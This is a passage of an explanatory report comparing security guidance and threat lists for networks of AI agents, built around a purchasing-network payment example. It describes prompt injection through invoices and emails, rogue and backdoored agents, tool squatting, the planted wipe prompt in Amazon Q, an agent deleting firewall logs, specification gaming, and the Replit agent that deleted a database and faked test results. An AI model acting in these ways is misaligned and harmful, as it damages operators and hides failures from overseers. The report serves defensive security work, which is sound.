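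The replies were friendlier than they might have been if the rules were binding. AmChamSG's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) came from the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies. The agency had already named the chamber as a partner in the draft, so the chamber was not an outside reviewer. It welcomed the confirmation that the addendum was supplementary and not mandatory. It did not object to the overall approach, and most of its comments asked how companies should put particular parts into practice.

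The chamber asked several questions about taint tracing, a method of following untrusted data through a system. It wanted to know how companies could detect such data without building expensive new systems, and how much they should rely on the method relative to other controls. It also asked for help deciding which data to trust, since this varies with a company's industry and size. It suggested that the guidance could recommend a data classification approach or an existing trust framework. A company that already labels documents by sensitivity could build on that work, but it would still need to assess trustworthiness separately, because a supplier's invoice may contain nothing secret and still carry an attack.

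The draft called for "adequate human oversight" where a system might overwhelm its human reviewers. AmChamSG asked how to judge what is adequate when a decision is irreversible and agents act faster than people. For example, if a network proposes 60 payments an hour and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the company needs at least two reviewers working without a break. With one reviewer, either the queue grows or the reviews get shorter. The company could review fewer payments, but then it has to decide which ones can safely go without review.

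The chamber's other requests mostly favoured existing requirements over new ones. On personal data, it preferred aligning with current cyber security certifications to creating separate rules for agents. It also wanted the addendum to cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, as a recognised benchmark for risk management and compliance. The final addendum cites that standard. The chamber's request may have led to the citation, but other participants may have asked for the same thing. The final addendum also kept the draft's main features, including its voluntary status and its attention to the whole life of a system.

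ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management processes, such as assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. A certificate would therefore show that the manufacturer has a process for managing its purchasing network, but not that the payment tool rejects an unknown bank account.

### Five classes of risk

Singapore's addendum starts from a particular system's workflow and capabilities. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which instead uses five general categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural and accountability risks.

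Privilege risks arise when agents have more access than they need, as in the agencies' example of a purchasing agent with access to email, contracts and payments. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation assembles and sets up a system. The agencies describe a customer support network in which a company adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access when the system starts. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored permissions instead of checking them again for each request. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker can then reach those that handle billing and refunds.

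The company in this example makes three mistakes, and correcting any one would have limited the damage. Reviewing the component might have led the company to give it less access. Checking each request afresh could have blocked the misuse of customer accounts, and separation could have protected refunds even after the first compromise.

Behaviour risks concern what agents do with the access they have. In the agencies' example, an employee with no special privileges asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs and nothing checks whether the employee is allowed to request that. No outsider or hidden text is involved. Agents can also cause trouble by pursuing a badly specified goal, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might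 disable security updates because they require restarts.

Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and outside services. They include the cascades and loops described earlier, and "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a name that resembles a legitimate one. A network that looks up tools while running could select the wrong one without any change to its own software.

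Accountability risks make it hard to establish what happened and who was responsible. If the purchasing network pays an invoice twice because of one misread digit, each agent has done roughly what its role required, and each may have a separate log. The agencies warn that fragmented records and opaque reasoning can make such errors hard to explain, which is a problem for a company that must show it complied with a law.

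These classes overlap. The fraudulent invoice exploits the design of the payment tool, the coordinator's behaviour and the structure of the network. A manufacturer that counted it under only one heading might fix one weakness and leave the others. The classes therefore work better as a checklist for each attack than as a way to sort attacks.

### From design to operation

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice into four stages: design, development, deployment and operation. The design advice is mainly for developers, the development advice is for developers and vendors, and the rest is for vendors and operators. A manufacturer that buys a finished purchasing network is an operator, but the agencies suggest that operators also consult the earlier stages when choosing a product. Some controls are hard to add later. For example, if the vendor gave all five agents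 one shared account, the manufacturer cannot give them separate permissions just by changing a setting.

The agencies recommend expanding an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and reducing them again after failures. The manufacturer might begin with a network that only drafts payments for an employee, then let it pay known suppliers up to £500 per invoice. That limit alone does not cap the total loss, because an attacker could submit a hundred invoices. Adding a limit of 20 payments a day would cap the loss at £10,000 a day whatever the agents do, provided the payment software enforces both limits.

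A successful phase does not prove that the next one will be safe. Attackers have little reason to target a network that can only draft payments, but they may become interested once it can move large sums. The agencies advise organisations to assess agents continuously against changing threats. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they also advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

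The agencies also consider analysis of separate components insufficient. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as money sent to a criminal. The next step is a diagram that shows who controls what and what information each controller receives. The analyst then examines every control action for ways in which it could lead to a loss, and finally traces the possible causes. STPA distinguishes four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, which in the purchasing network might look like this for an instruction to pay a supplier:

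| How the instruction can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | An honest supplier changes banks and never receives its money |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | The coordinator orders payment of the fraudulent invoice |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The coordinator orders payment before the checking agent has replied |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

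Three of these four losses can occur without an attacker, and a test of each agent alone might miss them. For example, the coordinator and the checking agent might both work correctly while a slow connection delays the checking agent's reply. The analysis would lead the manufacturer to require that the payment tool receive an approval for the exact payment before it sends money.

However, STPA depends on an accurate diagram. An analyst can draw one for five fixed agents, but some networks create sub-agents while they work. The manufacturer would have to forbid this or limit it to types of agent the diagram already covers.

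### Low-risk tasks and critical infrastructure

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which is their most restrictive recommendation. Yet they open their introduction by saying that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support mission-critical capabilities. They address the guidance to critical infrastructure operators, among others.

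The tension is smaller if the restriction applies to tasks rather than sectors. A power company, for example, might use an agent to sort maintenance manuals, where an error would not cut off anyone's electricity. But support for a mission-critical capability is still hard to describe as low-risk, because the mission depends on that capability.

Another explanation is that the agencies describe current practice and recommend something more cautious. If so, some current uses in defence and infrastructure go beyond the advice. But the agencies do not name those uses or tell organisations to stop them. They call for security controls to protect national security and critical infrastructure, which suggests that they expect such use to continue.

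The guidance's conclusion is also softer than its introduction. In the conclusion, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that riskier tasks may follow. The detailed advice supports this interpretation, because it includes human approval for high-stakes actions, network connections and the deletion of critical records. An organisation that followed the stricter introduction would rarely need these controls, except to guard against an agent that strays from its task.

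The guidance is most coherent if low-risk tasks are the default until practices and standards mature, and the stronger controls are for organisations that go further. But the agencies give no threshold for when the default ends. They ask organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and let each organisation decide which combinations count as low-risk. An organisation under pressure to save money could easily classify its own project as low-risk.

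The purchasing network shows the difficulty. A single £50 payment to a known supplier seems low-risk, but a thousand such payments a day amount to £50,000, and supplier contracts may be sensitive whatever the size of the payment. The manufacturer will judge the risk to be lower if it assesses each payment separately than if it assesses the network's total authority over a month. Assessing the total is more appropriate because one attack can affect many payments.

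The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive work, including removing processes that add little value. Much of the manufacturer's work might need no agent, because conventional software can compare an invoice with an order and pay if the supplier, price and bank account match exactly. An agent could help employees with the remaining invoices. It would then handle fewer payments and would not need to send money itself.

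### Singapore's governance framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which covers responsibility and the people who use agents as well as security. Under its four parts, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and help end users to act responsibly.

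The framework and the addendum overlap in the first and third parts, where both call for limits on agents' access to tools and data. They differ more in whom they help. A security engineer can use the addendum to choose controls for the payment tool, while the head of purchasing would get more from the framework in deciding who answers for a wrong payment and when a person must approve the network's work. The framework also deals with automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. This affects the adequacy of human oversight, which AmChamSG raised, because even a reviewer with enough time may approve everything.

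The framework is voluntary too. A company that followed it without the addendum would have a manager accountable for the purchasing network but few details on how to secure it.

### NIST's work on agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body, publishes security standards that organisations in many countries use. Its work on agents is at an earlier stage than Singapore's addendum, and much of it has been collecting evidence. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a request for information that asked companies and researchers about threats specific to agents, ways to secure and test agents, and ways to limit their access in the environments where they run. The request covered attacks through an agent's input, tampering with models, and harm from models that pursue the wrong objective even when nobody has attacked them.

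The following month, the centre announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, American participation in international standards bodies, open protocols for agents, and research into agent security and identity. Neither the request nor the initiative requires companies to do anything. They matter because they may lead to common protocols, which could determine the security features vendors include by default.

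NIST's planned control overlays are closer to practical guidance. The institute already publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls for information systems. An overlay adapts this catalogue to a particular use by identifying the relevant controls, adding or removing some, and explaining how to apply the rest. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for five uses of AI, including separate ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

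The catalogue already includes least privilege, for instance. An overlay for a single agent could explain how to limit the account its tools run under. An overlay for several agents would also need to cover what authority one agent passes to another along with a task. An organisation that uses the catalogue could then extend its existing records and audits to agents instead of adopting a separate system.

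It is sensible to separate single-agent from multi-agent use, because a network can fail even when each agent works as intended. But the boundary may be less clear in practice. An agent that creates a sub-agent for part of a task starts as a single-agent system and becomes a network while it runs. A company that chose the single-agent overlay for it would have the wrong controls, so the choice should depend on what the system can do rather than how many agents it starts with.

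### From a UK code to a European standard

The United Kingdom instead used its government advice as the basis for an international standard. In January 2025, the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles ranging from secure design to the disposal of data and models. It planned from the start to base a standard on the code through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), an independent body whose members include companies and governments. ETSI first issued a technical specification, and by early 2026 it had produced a European Standard, EN 304 223. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list both the code and the standard as further reading.

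The code applies to AI systems generally, including agents. One provision especially relevant to agents requires developers and operators to give an AI system that interacts with other systems only the permissions it needs, and to assess the risks of those permissions. The manufacturer could apply this to each of its five agents. The code is less helpful for deciding whether one agent should use its permissions in response to a message from another.

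Some provisions of the code use the word "shall" to mark what an organisation must do if it wants to claim compliance. The code is voluntary, so the word does not create a legal duty, and the same is true in a European Standard. Converting the code into a standard does make its requirements easier to use in contracts, because a buyer can name EN 304 223 and ask for evidence that a product meets it. If the buyer writes this into its contract with a vendor, the vendor has a binding duty even though the standard is voluntary.

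### Where the law binds

The following table compares the main documents. Ignoring the voluntary ones is not in itself illegal, but an organisation may still break the law if poor security leads to harm.

| Document | Issuer and date | Legal force | Treatment of agent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addendum on securing agentic AI | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore; draft October 2025, final June 2026 | Voluntary | Workflow mapping and controls by capability |
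| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six agencies from five countries; May 2026 | Voluntary | Structural risks, including rogue agents and altered messages |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority; January 2026 | Voluntary | Covered within wider advice on risk and accountability |
| Control overlays for AI | NIST; concept paper August 2025 | Voluntary for private companies | Separate overlay planned for multi-agent use |
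| AI security code and EN 304 223 | UK government, January 2025; ETSI, by early 2026 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires compliance | General rules for AI systems, including limits on permissions |
| AI Act | European Union; 2024, amended 2026 | Binding | Duties for AI systems and models, with no separate category for networks |

Private companies in the United States can choose whether to use NIST's catalogue of controls, but federal law requires government agencies to apply controls from it to their information systems. Those requirements still apply when an AI agent works inside such a system, even though NIST has not yet finished an overlay for agents.

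Laws that never mention agents can also apply. If the purchasing network handles personal data about suppliers' employees in the EU or the UK, data protection law requires the manufacturer to secure that data. In Singapore, the Cybersecurity Act imposes duties on owners of critical information infrastructure, such as computer systems essential to the electricity supply. An owner that adds agents to such a system still has those duties, whether or not it follows the voluntary addendum.

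Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout their lives. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. It does not name prompt injection, but the general duty would cover instructions hidden in a document, which arguably also count as inputs that cause a mistake.

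High-risk status under the Act depends mainly on what a system is for, not on how many agents it contains or how freely they act. High-risk uses include certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure. An invoice network would probably not be high-risk, even with the highest level of autonomy and access to a large bank account, but a much simpler system that ranks job applicants could be. The legal category is therefore a poor guide to the manufacturer's security risk.

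These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, a company that deploys a high-risk agent has to look to voluntary guidance and other laws for security requirements.

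A separate duty already applies to the largest AI models. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the company that supplies the model, not on a manufacturer that builds agents with it. Protecting a model from theft or alteration also does not prevent an unaltered model from treating a fraudulent invoice as genuine.

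## Industry threat lists, protocols and shared components

National guidance leaves much of the technical detail to industry. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to model threats before they deploy agents, and recommend using OWASP's GenAI Security Project and MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base to identify those threats. OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free advice on software security, and MITRE is a US non-profit research company. Companies designed the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and supply many of the tools.

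### OWASP's threats to networks of agents

OWASP's first list of threats to agents, published in February 2025, had 15 entries. The December version, *Agentic AI* (2025), has 17, with the addition of abuse of agent protocols (T16) and supply chain compromise (T17). A system owner finds the relevant entries by answering six questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory or needs people to approve its work. The last question is whether the system has several interacting agents. If it does, T12, T13 and T14 are relevant.

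T12, agent communication poisoning, covers attackers who insert false information into the communication between agents. They might forge messages to fake a consensus, delay messages, or provoke disagreements until the agents can no longer solve problems together. The false information can spread quickly from agent to agent or slowly corrupt their reasoning. OWASP recommends authenticating messages, setting rules for what they may contain, monitoring the traffic, and requiring several agents to agree on critical decisions. In the purchasing network, requiring agreement would add little protection if every agent relied on the intake agent's summary.

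T13 covers rogue agents, which may be intruders or compromised legitimate agents. One might pose as the agent that approves payments. Another might pass a fraudulent transaction through several agents with few privileges, so that their partial approvals bypass a manual check. OWASP also describes an "infectious backdoor", in which other agents absorb malicious logic from one agent's output. It acknowledges that no cryptographic method can yet attest to a language model's integrity, so operators must rely on controlled hosting, red teaming and monitoring. When they find a rogue agent, they should isolate it with its memory and message history, and watch for its return under another identity.

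T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems, covers people exploiting how agents delegate work. An attacker could send a request back and forth between two agents until the system grants it on the assumption that it has already been validated. A fraudster could get separate agents to each approve part of an identity that would fail a full check, or flood security agents with urgent tasks so that they miss a real threat. Remedies include limiting delegation, authenticating agents to each other, and dividing tasks so that an attacker who controls one agent does not gain the next agent's privileges.

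The three entries overlap, since a person can carry out a T14 attack by using a rogue agent (T13) to send forged messages (T12). Distinguishing them still helps in choosing a defence, because signing messages protects the channel but does not stop a rogue agent with a valid key from signing false messages.

### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

In December 2025, OWASP also released a shorter list for organisations that need to set priorities. The table shows the incidents that *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) named when the list was launched.

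| Risk | What happens | Incident named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Planted text steers an agent towards an attacker's aim | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | An agent uses permitted tools harmfully | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent acts with access it should not have | None |
| ASI04 Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent brings in malicious logic | GitHub MCP exploit |
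| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | An agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT code execution |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False stored text distorts later work | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads from agent to agent | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust an agent | None |
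| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and may conceal it | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these "are not theoretical risks", and they give good examples for single agents. In EchoLeak, a hidden prompt in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data using the victim's permissions. But they name no incident for ASI07 or ASI08, the two risks most specific to networks.

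In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates ASI07 with an attacker who registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description. His example for ASI08 is a detection agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, after which other agents shut down parts of the company's own network. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither has a named victim. The evidence for these two risks comes more from experiments like those of Triedman and colleagues than from recorded attacks.

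OWASP's two lists also classify the same incidents differently. In the Replit case, an autonomous coding agent deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. The Top 10 classifies this as a rogue agent, while the longer list puts it under supply chain attacks, although no attacker was involved. The Amazon Q incident is tool misuse in one list and a supply chain compromise in the other. These differences matter if companies choose fixes based on the label. A company that treats the Replit case as a rogue agent may buy monitoring software, but OWASP partly blames poor separation between test and production environments, which the company could correct without a new product.

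### MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS

MAESTRO, a method from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, starts from the system's architecture instead of a list of attacks. It divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer, then for attacks that cross between layers, and finally ranks the risks and chooses defences.

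OWASP describes MAESTRO as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, an older method that sorts threats to conventional software into six kinds, such as spoofing and tampering. But OWASP did not base its own list on MAESTRO, because a formal method can deter newcomers and because MAESTRO also covers ordinary software and machine learning threats. This breadth could be an advantage for the manufacturer, because an attacker who breaks into the server that hosts the payments agent does not need to fool a model.

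MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. It also includes case studies. Security teams that already use ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base for conventional intrusions, will recognise the format. They can use ATLAS to record the steps of an attack in order and check whether they would detect each one.

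The malicious supplier email shows how differently the four schemes divide up one attack.

| Scheme | Where the email fits | What the scheme helps with |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's 17 threats | T2 (tool misuse), T12 and T14; T15 (human manipulation) if a person approves the payment | Finding remedies for each threat |
| OWASP's Top 10 | ASI02 and ASI08, arguably ASI01; ASI09 if a person approves | Setting priorities |
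| MAESTRO | Enters through data operations, misleads the models, and spreads in the agent ecosystem | Deciding which part of the system to change |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then use of an agent's tool, then financial harm | Planning detection and tests |

With all four schemes, an analyst can trace an attack from outside text to a harmful action through a legitimate tool. The schemes differ more on the steps in between. OWASP gives an example of almost the same fraud, in which an attacker gets an office assistant to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user makes the transfer. OWASP places this under T15 because the assistant misleads a person. If the company then automates the approval, the same fraud falls under other headings.

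Goal hijack doesn't quite describe this attack, because the network's goal never changes. The network still tries to pay valid invoices, and the attacker has only supplied false information about one of them. Summaries of ASI07 differ in scope. Sotiropoulos includes a lack of "semantic validation" between agents, meaning that nothing checks the content of their messages. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* mentions only weak authentication and integrity checks. A manufacturer that relied on Microsoft's summary could sign every message and consider the risk dealt with, but still pay the attacker.

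ATLAS describes adversaries, so an accident like the misread digit that causes a double payment doesn't fit it naturally. ASI08 does cover a single fault that spreads.

Other omissions come from relying on known attacks. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) compared a companion OWASP guide with research on what could go wrong in principle. They found that the guide did not cover a planning agent that overrides a verifying agent's objections, or a verifying agent that inherits the power to carry out tasks. They also describe attackers who split a harmful job among agents that each comply with their own rules. The guide only partly covered "goal drift", in which a task changes a little with each handoff although nobody intends harm.

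Their comparison predates the December lists, which close some of the gaps. ASI03, for example, includes inherited roles. They also warn that a defensive filter that rephrases messages can remove context. If the intake agent writes "the sender claims that the account is verified" and the filter shortens this to "the account is verified", the filter has made the fraud easier. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt do not estimate how often any of these failures occurs, so their list is better for designing tests than for setting priorities.

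### How MCP connects an agent to a tool

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, and many vendors have since adopted it. The agent's software contains an MCP client, and a program called an MCP server offers the tools. For example, the records agent could use MCP to reach the supplier register.

The operator first configures the server's address, perhaps after finding it in a registry. The client then requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and input format, which the client adds to the model's context. For example, a tool called "get_supplier" might require a supplier number and return that supplier's details.

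When the coordinator requests a supplier's bank account, the records agent's model selects the tool and fills in the supplier number. The client sends the tool call, the server looks up the record, and the client adds the answer to the context. If the server changes its tools, it can notify the client, which requests the new list.

Text from the server therefore reaches the model twice, in the description and in the result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this two-way connection lets a tool send arbitrary instructions back to the model. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a tool for the code-hosting service GitHub returns output that suggests further actions. The agent treats the suggestions as part of its workflow and carries them out with its own credentials.

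The November 2025 edition of the MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, such as a label that it only reads data, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Authorisation is optional. The specification recommends but does not require that clients check results before passing them to the model and ask users to confirm sensitive operations. It states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The implementer has to decide which servers to trust, which operations are sensitive and which results are suspicious.

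### How A2A connects two agents

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 for agents that may belong to different companies. For example, before ordering payment, the manufacturer's coordinator could use it to ask a haulage company's agent to confirm that goods had arrived.

The coordinator's software retrieves the haulage agent's "agent card", a file that contains the agent's name, address, skills and authentication requirements. If the card lists delivery confirmation as a skill, the coordinator sends a message with the order number. The haulage agent can answer directly, or create a task with its own identifier and report progress on it. It might ask for a missing postcode and then return a delivery record.

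The coordinator doesn't see the haulage agent's tools, memory or instructions. This lets companies cooperate without exposing their internal systems, but it also hides how the agent reached its answer. A reply that the goods arrived might be based on a signed receipt or a guess. The manufacturer can ask for the receipt, but A2A doesn't require the other side to provide it.

The A2A specification requires encrypted connections in production and has servers authenticate incoming requests using the method listed on their agent cards. Each company decides what an authenticated agent may do. Signatures on agent cards are optional, and a company that doesn't check them is more exposed to a copied description like the one in Sotiropoulos's example.

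OWASP describes several attacks on such exchanges under T16. In one, a malicious agent exploits missing checks in an A2A exchange to trigger a sensitive action, such as deleting data, without the user's consent. In another, an attacker tampers with an MCP server's response, and an agent accepts the added text as trusted context. OWASP's advice includes validating tool descriptions as well as messages. Sotiropoulos says that adoption of the communication protocols is nearly universal, but that the registries in which companies list agents and MCP servers have strong standards support and weak implementations. Neither protocol checks whether a statement is true, so both would pass on the false note about the supplier's account.

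### Tools and agents as a supply chain

A company that connects an outside tool also relies on the tool's publisher, the software packages inside it, and anyone who can change them. Suppose the purchasing network depends on 20 outside components, each with an illustrative 1% chance of a malicious release in a given year. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one malicious release that year is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), and it rises quickly with the number of components.

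An attacker can get into this chain by squatting, for example by naming a tool "supplier-registry" when the real one is "supplier-register". They could also give a tool a distinct name and a misleading description. OWASP warns that overly broad descriptions in a shared registry lead agents to call a tool under false assumptions and leak data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest a standard description format that excludes persuasive language. This would make tools easier to compare, although a neutrally worded description can still be false.

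A later change to an approved component is harder to notice, because the company has already done its checks. The agencies recommend a trusted registry of third-party components, a list of approved tools and versions that the company regularly verifies, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a product.

An approved registry stops an agent from choosing a lookalike tool if the software blocks everything outside the registry. It does not help if an attacker takes over an approved publisher's account. It also depends on the initial review, which may miss a harmful tool that behaves well until it receives a particular input.

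Pinning a tool to one version keeps new releases from reaching the agent until someone has examined them, but it also delays security fixes. It offers much less protection when the tool runs on its publisher's server, because the publisher can change the program without changing its address. The manufacturer could store a digital fingerprint of the tool's description and block the tool if the description changes, though this would not detect a change in what the tool does with the data.

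If researchers find a malicious package, the manufacturer can check its inventory to see which of its five agents contain it. The inventory cannot identify a malicious package that nobody has reported, and it goes out of date if agents load packages while they run. OWASP recommends extending inventories to models and agents, and signing prompt templates and tool definitions as well as code.

### The Amazon Q compromise

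In July 2025, an attacker added a prompt to the public code repository for Amazon Q, a coding agent for the Visual Studio Code editor. According to OWASP, the prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's system to a near-factory state. Amazon unknowingly published it in version 1.84.0, which affected thousands of developers. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and it changed no customer environments. The company revoked the credentials involved, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

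A registry of approved publishers would not have stopped this release, because it came from Amazon under the correct name. A signature would have confirmed only that Amazon published it. Developers who had pinned an earlier version were safe, but anyone who had pinned version 1.84.0 would have kept the malicious prompt until they changed the pinned version. An inventory would have shown a company which machines needed the update.

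Customers escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake, not because of any of these controls. Limiting what the agent could delete would have reduced the damage if the attacker's code had worked. The case also shows that prompts need the same review as program code. OWASP advises companies to keep prompts under version control and have a second person check each change.

### The role of vendors

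Many of the people who write these frameworks work for companies that sell protection against the risks in them. OWASP's (2025) press release identifies one of the Top 10's leaders as a manager at the security company Tenable. It also includes an endorsement in which the security company HUMAN promotes its product AgenticTrust. Palo Alto Networks collaborated with OWASP, and its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches several of the risks to features of the company's own product. Vendors may emphasise risks that their products address and recommend remedies that they can sell.

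OWASP has some safeguards against this. More than 100 people contributed to the Top 10, and its review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos also lists Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's financial regulator among those consulted, all of which are more likely to buy security products than to sell them. Some of the advice goes against vendors' interests. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the Top 10 introduces the principle of "least agency", which is that companies should give agents only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. A company that follows it may buy fewer agents and less software to monitor them.

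Vendors also have data about attacks that outsiders lack. Microsoft can examine Copilot's internal records after an attack, and a security company can compare attacks on many customers. A list written only by academics and officials would probably contain fewer real incidents, and it might come too late to help the first companies that deploy agents.

The bias matters more in the remedies than in the descriptions of attacks. Other researchers can often reproduce an attack, but OWASP recommends measures such as trust scores for agents and "probabilistic truth-checking" without giving detection or error rates. Agreement between frameworks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people work on several of them. Sotiropoulos wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's AI security code, and Ken Huang, who created MAESTRO, contributed to the Top 10. A manufacturer can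 reasonably use OWASP's lists to decide which attacks to test, and ask each vendor for attack success rates with and without its product.

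## Agent identity and delegated authority

Before the payments agent in the purchasing network sends £4,200, the payment tool could check which agent is making the request (authentication), what that agent may do (authorisation) and on whose behalf it is acting (delegation). In delegation, one agent or person passes a task and some authority to another. A system can still fail if it checks only two of these. In the six agencies' example, authentication and authorisation both worked when the update agent deleted firewall logs, but nothing checked whether the employee had authority over the logs.

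Some organisations blur the three by letting an agent use a person's account. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST security and identity specialists, describes this as an increasingly common shortcut. If the head of purchasing lends the coordinator her login, the bank's records attribute every payment it makes to her. The coordinator can also do anything else her account allows, such as approve staff expenses. Giving the agent its own identity avoids both problems, provided the records also link the agent to her.

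### Five controls on one payment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers give each agent a distinct cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. For example, the software around a payments agent can hold a private key, while a certificate links the matching public key to the agent's name. When the agent contacts the payment tool, the tool can send a random number for the agent's software to sign with the private key, then verify the signature with the public key. The model never needs the private key, so the operator should keep it out of any file the agent can read. Otherwise, a malicious prompt could get the model to reveal it.

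If all five agents shared one key, an attacker who stole it from the intake agent could pose as the payments agent. The manufacturer could not cancel the key without stopping the whole network.

Next, the payment tool looks up the key in a registry of approved agents and their roles. The agencies advise denying access to any agent or key that the registry does not list. An attacker who copies the payments agent's name and description still does not have its private key. The agencies also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. An unlisted agent may be an intruder, and a listed agent that no longer runs may have left behind a working key.

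Sub-agents need their own identities too. If a coordinator starts a sub-agent to read a contract and lets it use the coordinator's identity, the records will attribute the sub-agent's actions to the coordinator. Giving the sub-agent a temporary identity that expires with the task would keep the two agents' actions separate in the records.

The third control is a short-lived credential, often called a token, that gives the agent access for one task. The agencies advise using these tokens instead of permanent secrets and having them expire when the task is complete. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and NIST warns that people often leave tokens and keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Someone who finds a token there after it expires cannot use it.

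Proof of possession also protects the token during its short life. The system ties the token to the agent's public key, and the agent's software must use the matching private key to sign a fresh proof with each request. A thief with only the token cannot produce that proof. NIST says one such method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, can mitigate many kinds of token theft.

Fourth, the agencies recommend a central policy decision point, a service that approves or denies each request as it arrives. The payment tool sends the service the agent's identity, the supplier and the amount, and receives a yes or no. If the manufacturer suspends the supplier at 14:03, a request at 14:04 fails even though the token is valid until 14:10. But an attacker who controls the service can approve anything, and when it is unavailable the manufacturer must either stop payments or make them unchecked. Stopping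 them is safer and fits the agencies' advice that systems should fail safely by default.

The fifth control is attestation, which checks that an agent is running the expected, unmodified code. Typically, protected hardware or the hosting platform calculates and signs a digital fingerprint of the program, and a verifier compares it with the fingerprint of the approved version. An operator can require a match before issuing a token, so that an altered payments agent does not receive one.

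Attestation provides less assurance for an AI agent than for conventional software. A malicious invoice changes the text in the intake agent's context but not the agent's program, so the fingerprint stays the same. And if an outside company hosts the model, the manufacturer may be able to attest only to its own software around the model.

### A ten-minute permission for one supplier

Agents also need rules for passing authority to each other. The agencies want to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and they call for delegations to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

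In the purchasing network, the head of purchasing might authorise payments of up to £20,000 to registered suppliers for the day. At 14:00, after the checking agent has approved a genuine invoice, the coordinator passes a small part of that authority to the payments agent.

| Permission | Supplier | Maximum | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing to coordinator | Any in the supplier register | £20,000 in total | 09:00–17:00 |
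| Coordinator to payments agent | The one on the invoice | £4,200 in a single payment | 14:00–14:10 |

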